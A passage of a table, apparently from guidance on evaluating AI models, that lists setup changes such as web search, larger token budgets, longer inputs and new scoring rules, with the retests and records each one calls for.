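| Web search | The upper bound, and claims about what the model knows | Run the same tasks with and without search, then rerun any with leaked answers after blocking the source | Search service, blocked sites and full search logs |
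| Many more tools in a product | "It can do this particular task" | Rerun the tasks that the customer relies on | The full list of tools and which ones the model used |
| A higher context limit, with the same weights and runs that stay below the old limit | None | No new test, only a check that nothing else changed | Old and new limits, and the longest run |
| Longer documents or conversations | "It can still do at least this much" | Add realistic material to the same tasks, at the lengths users will need | Input length, position of the task and any text that the harness removed |
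| A larger token budget | The upper bound and the ranking | Test at several budgets, up to the largest that an attacker could afford or until the score stops rising | Token limit, tokens used, compaction settings and runs that reached the limit |
| A new scoring rule or curve-fitting method | Any comparison with older scores | Rescore the saved attempts from both models or both dates | Old and new rules, and the attempts whose result changed |
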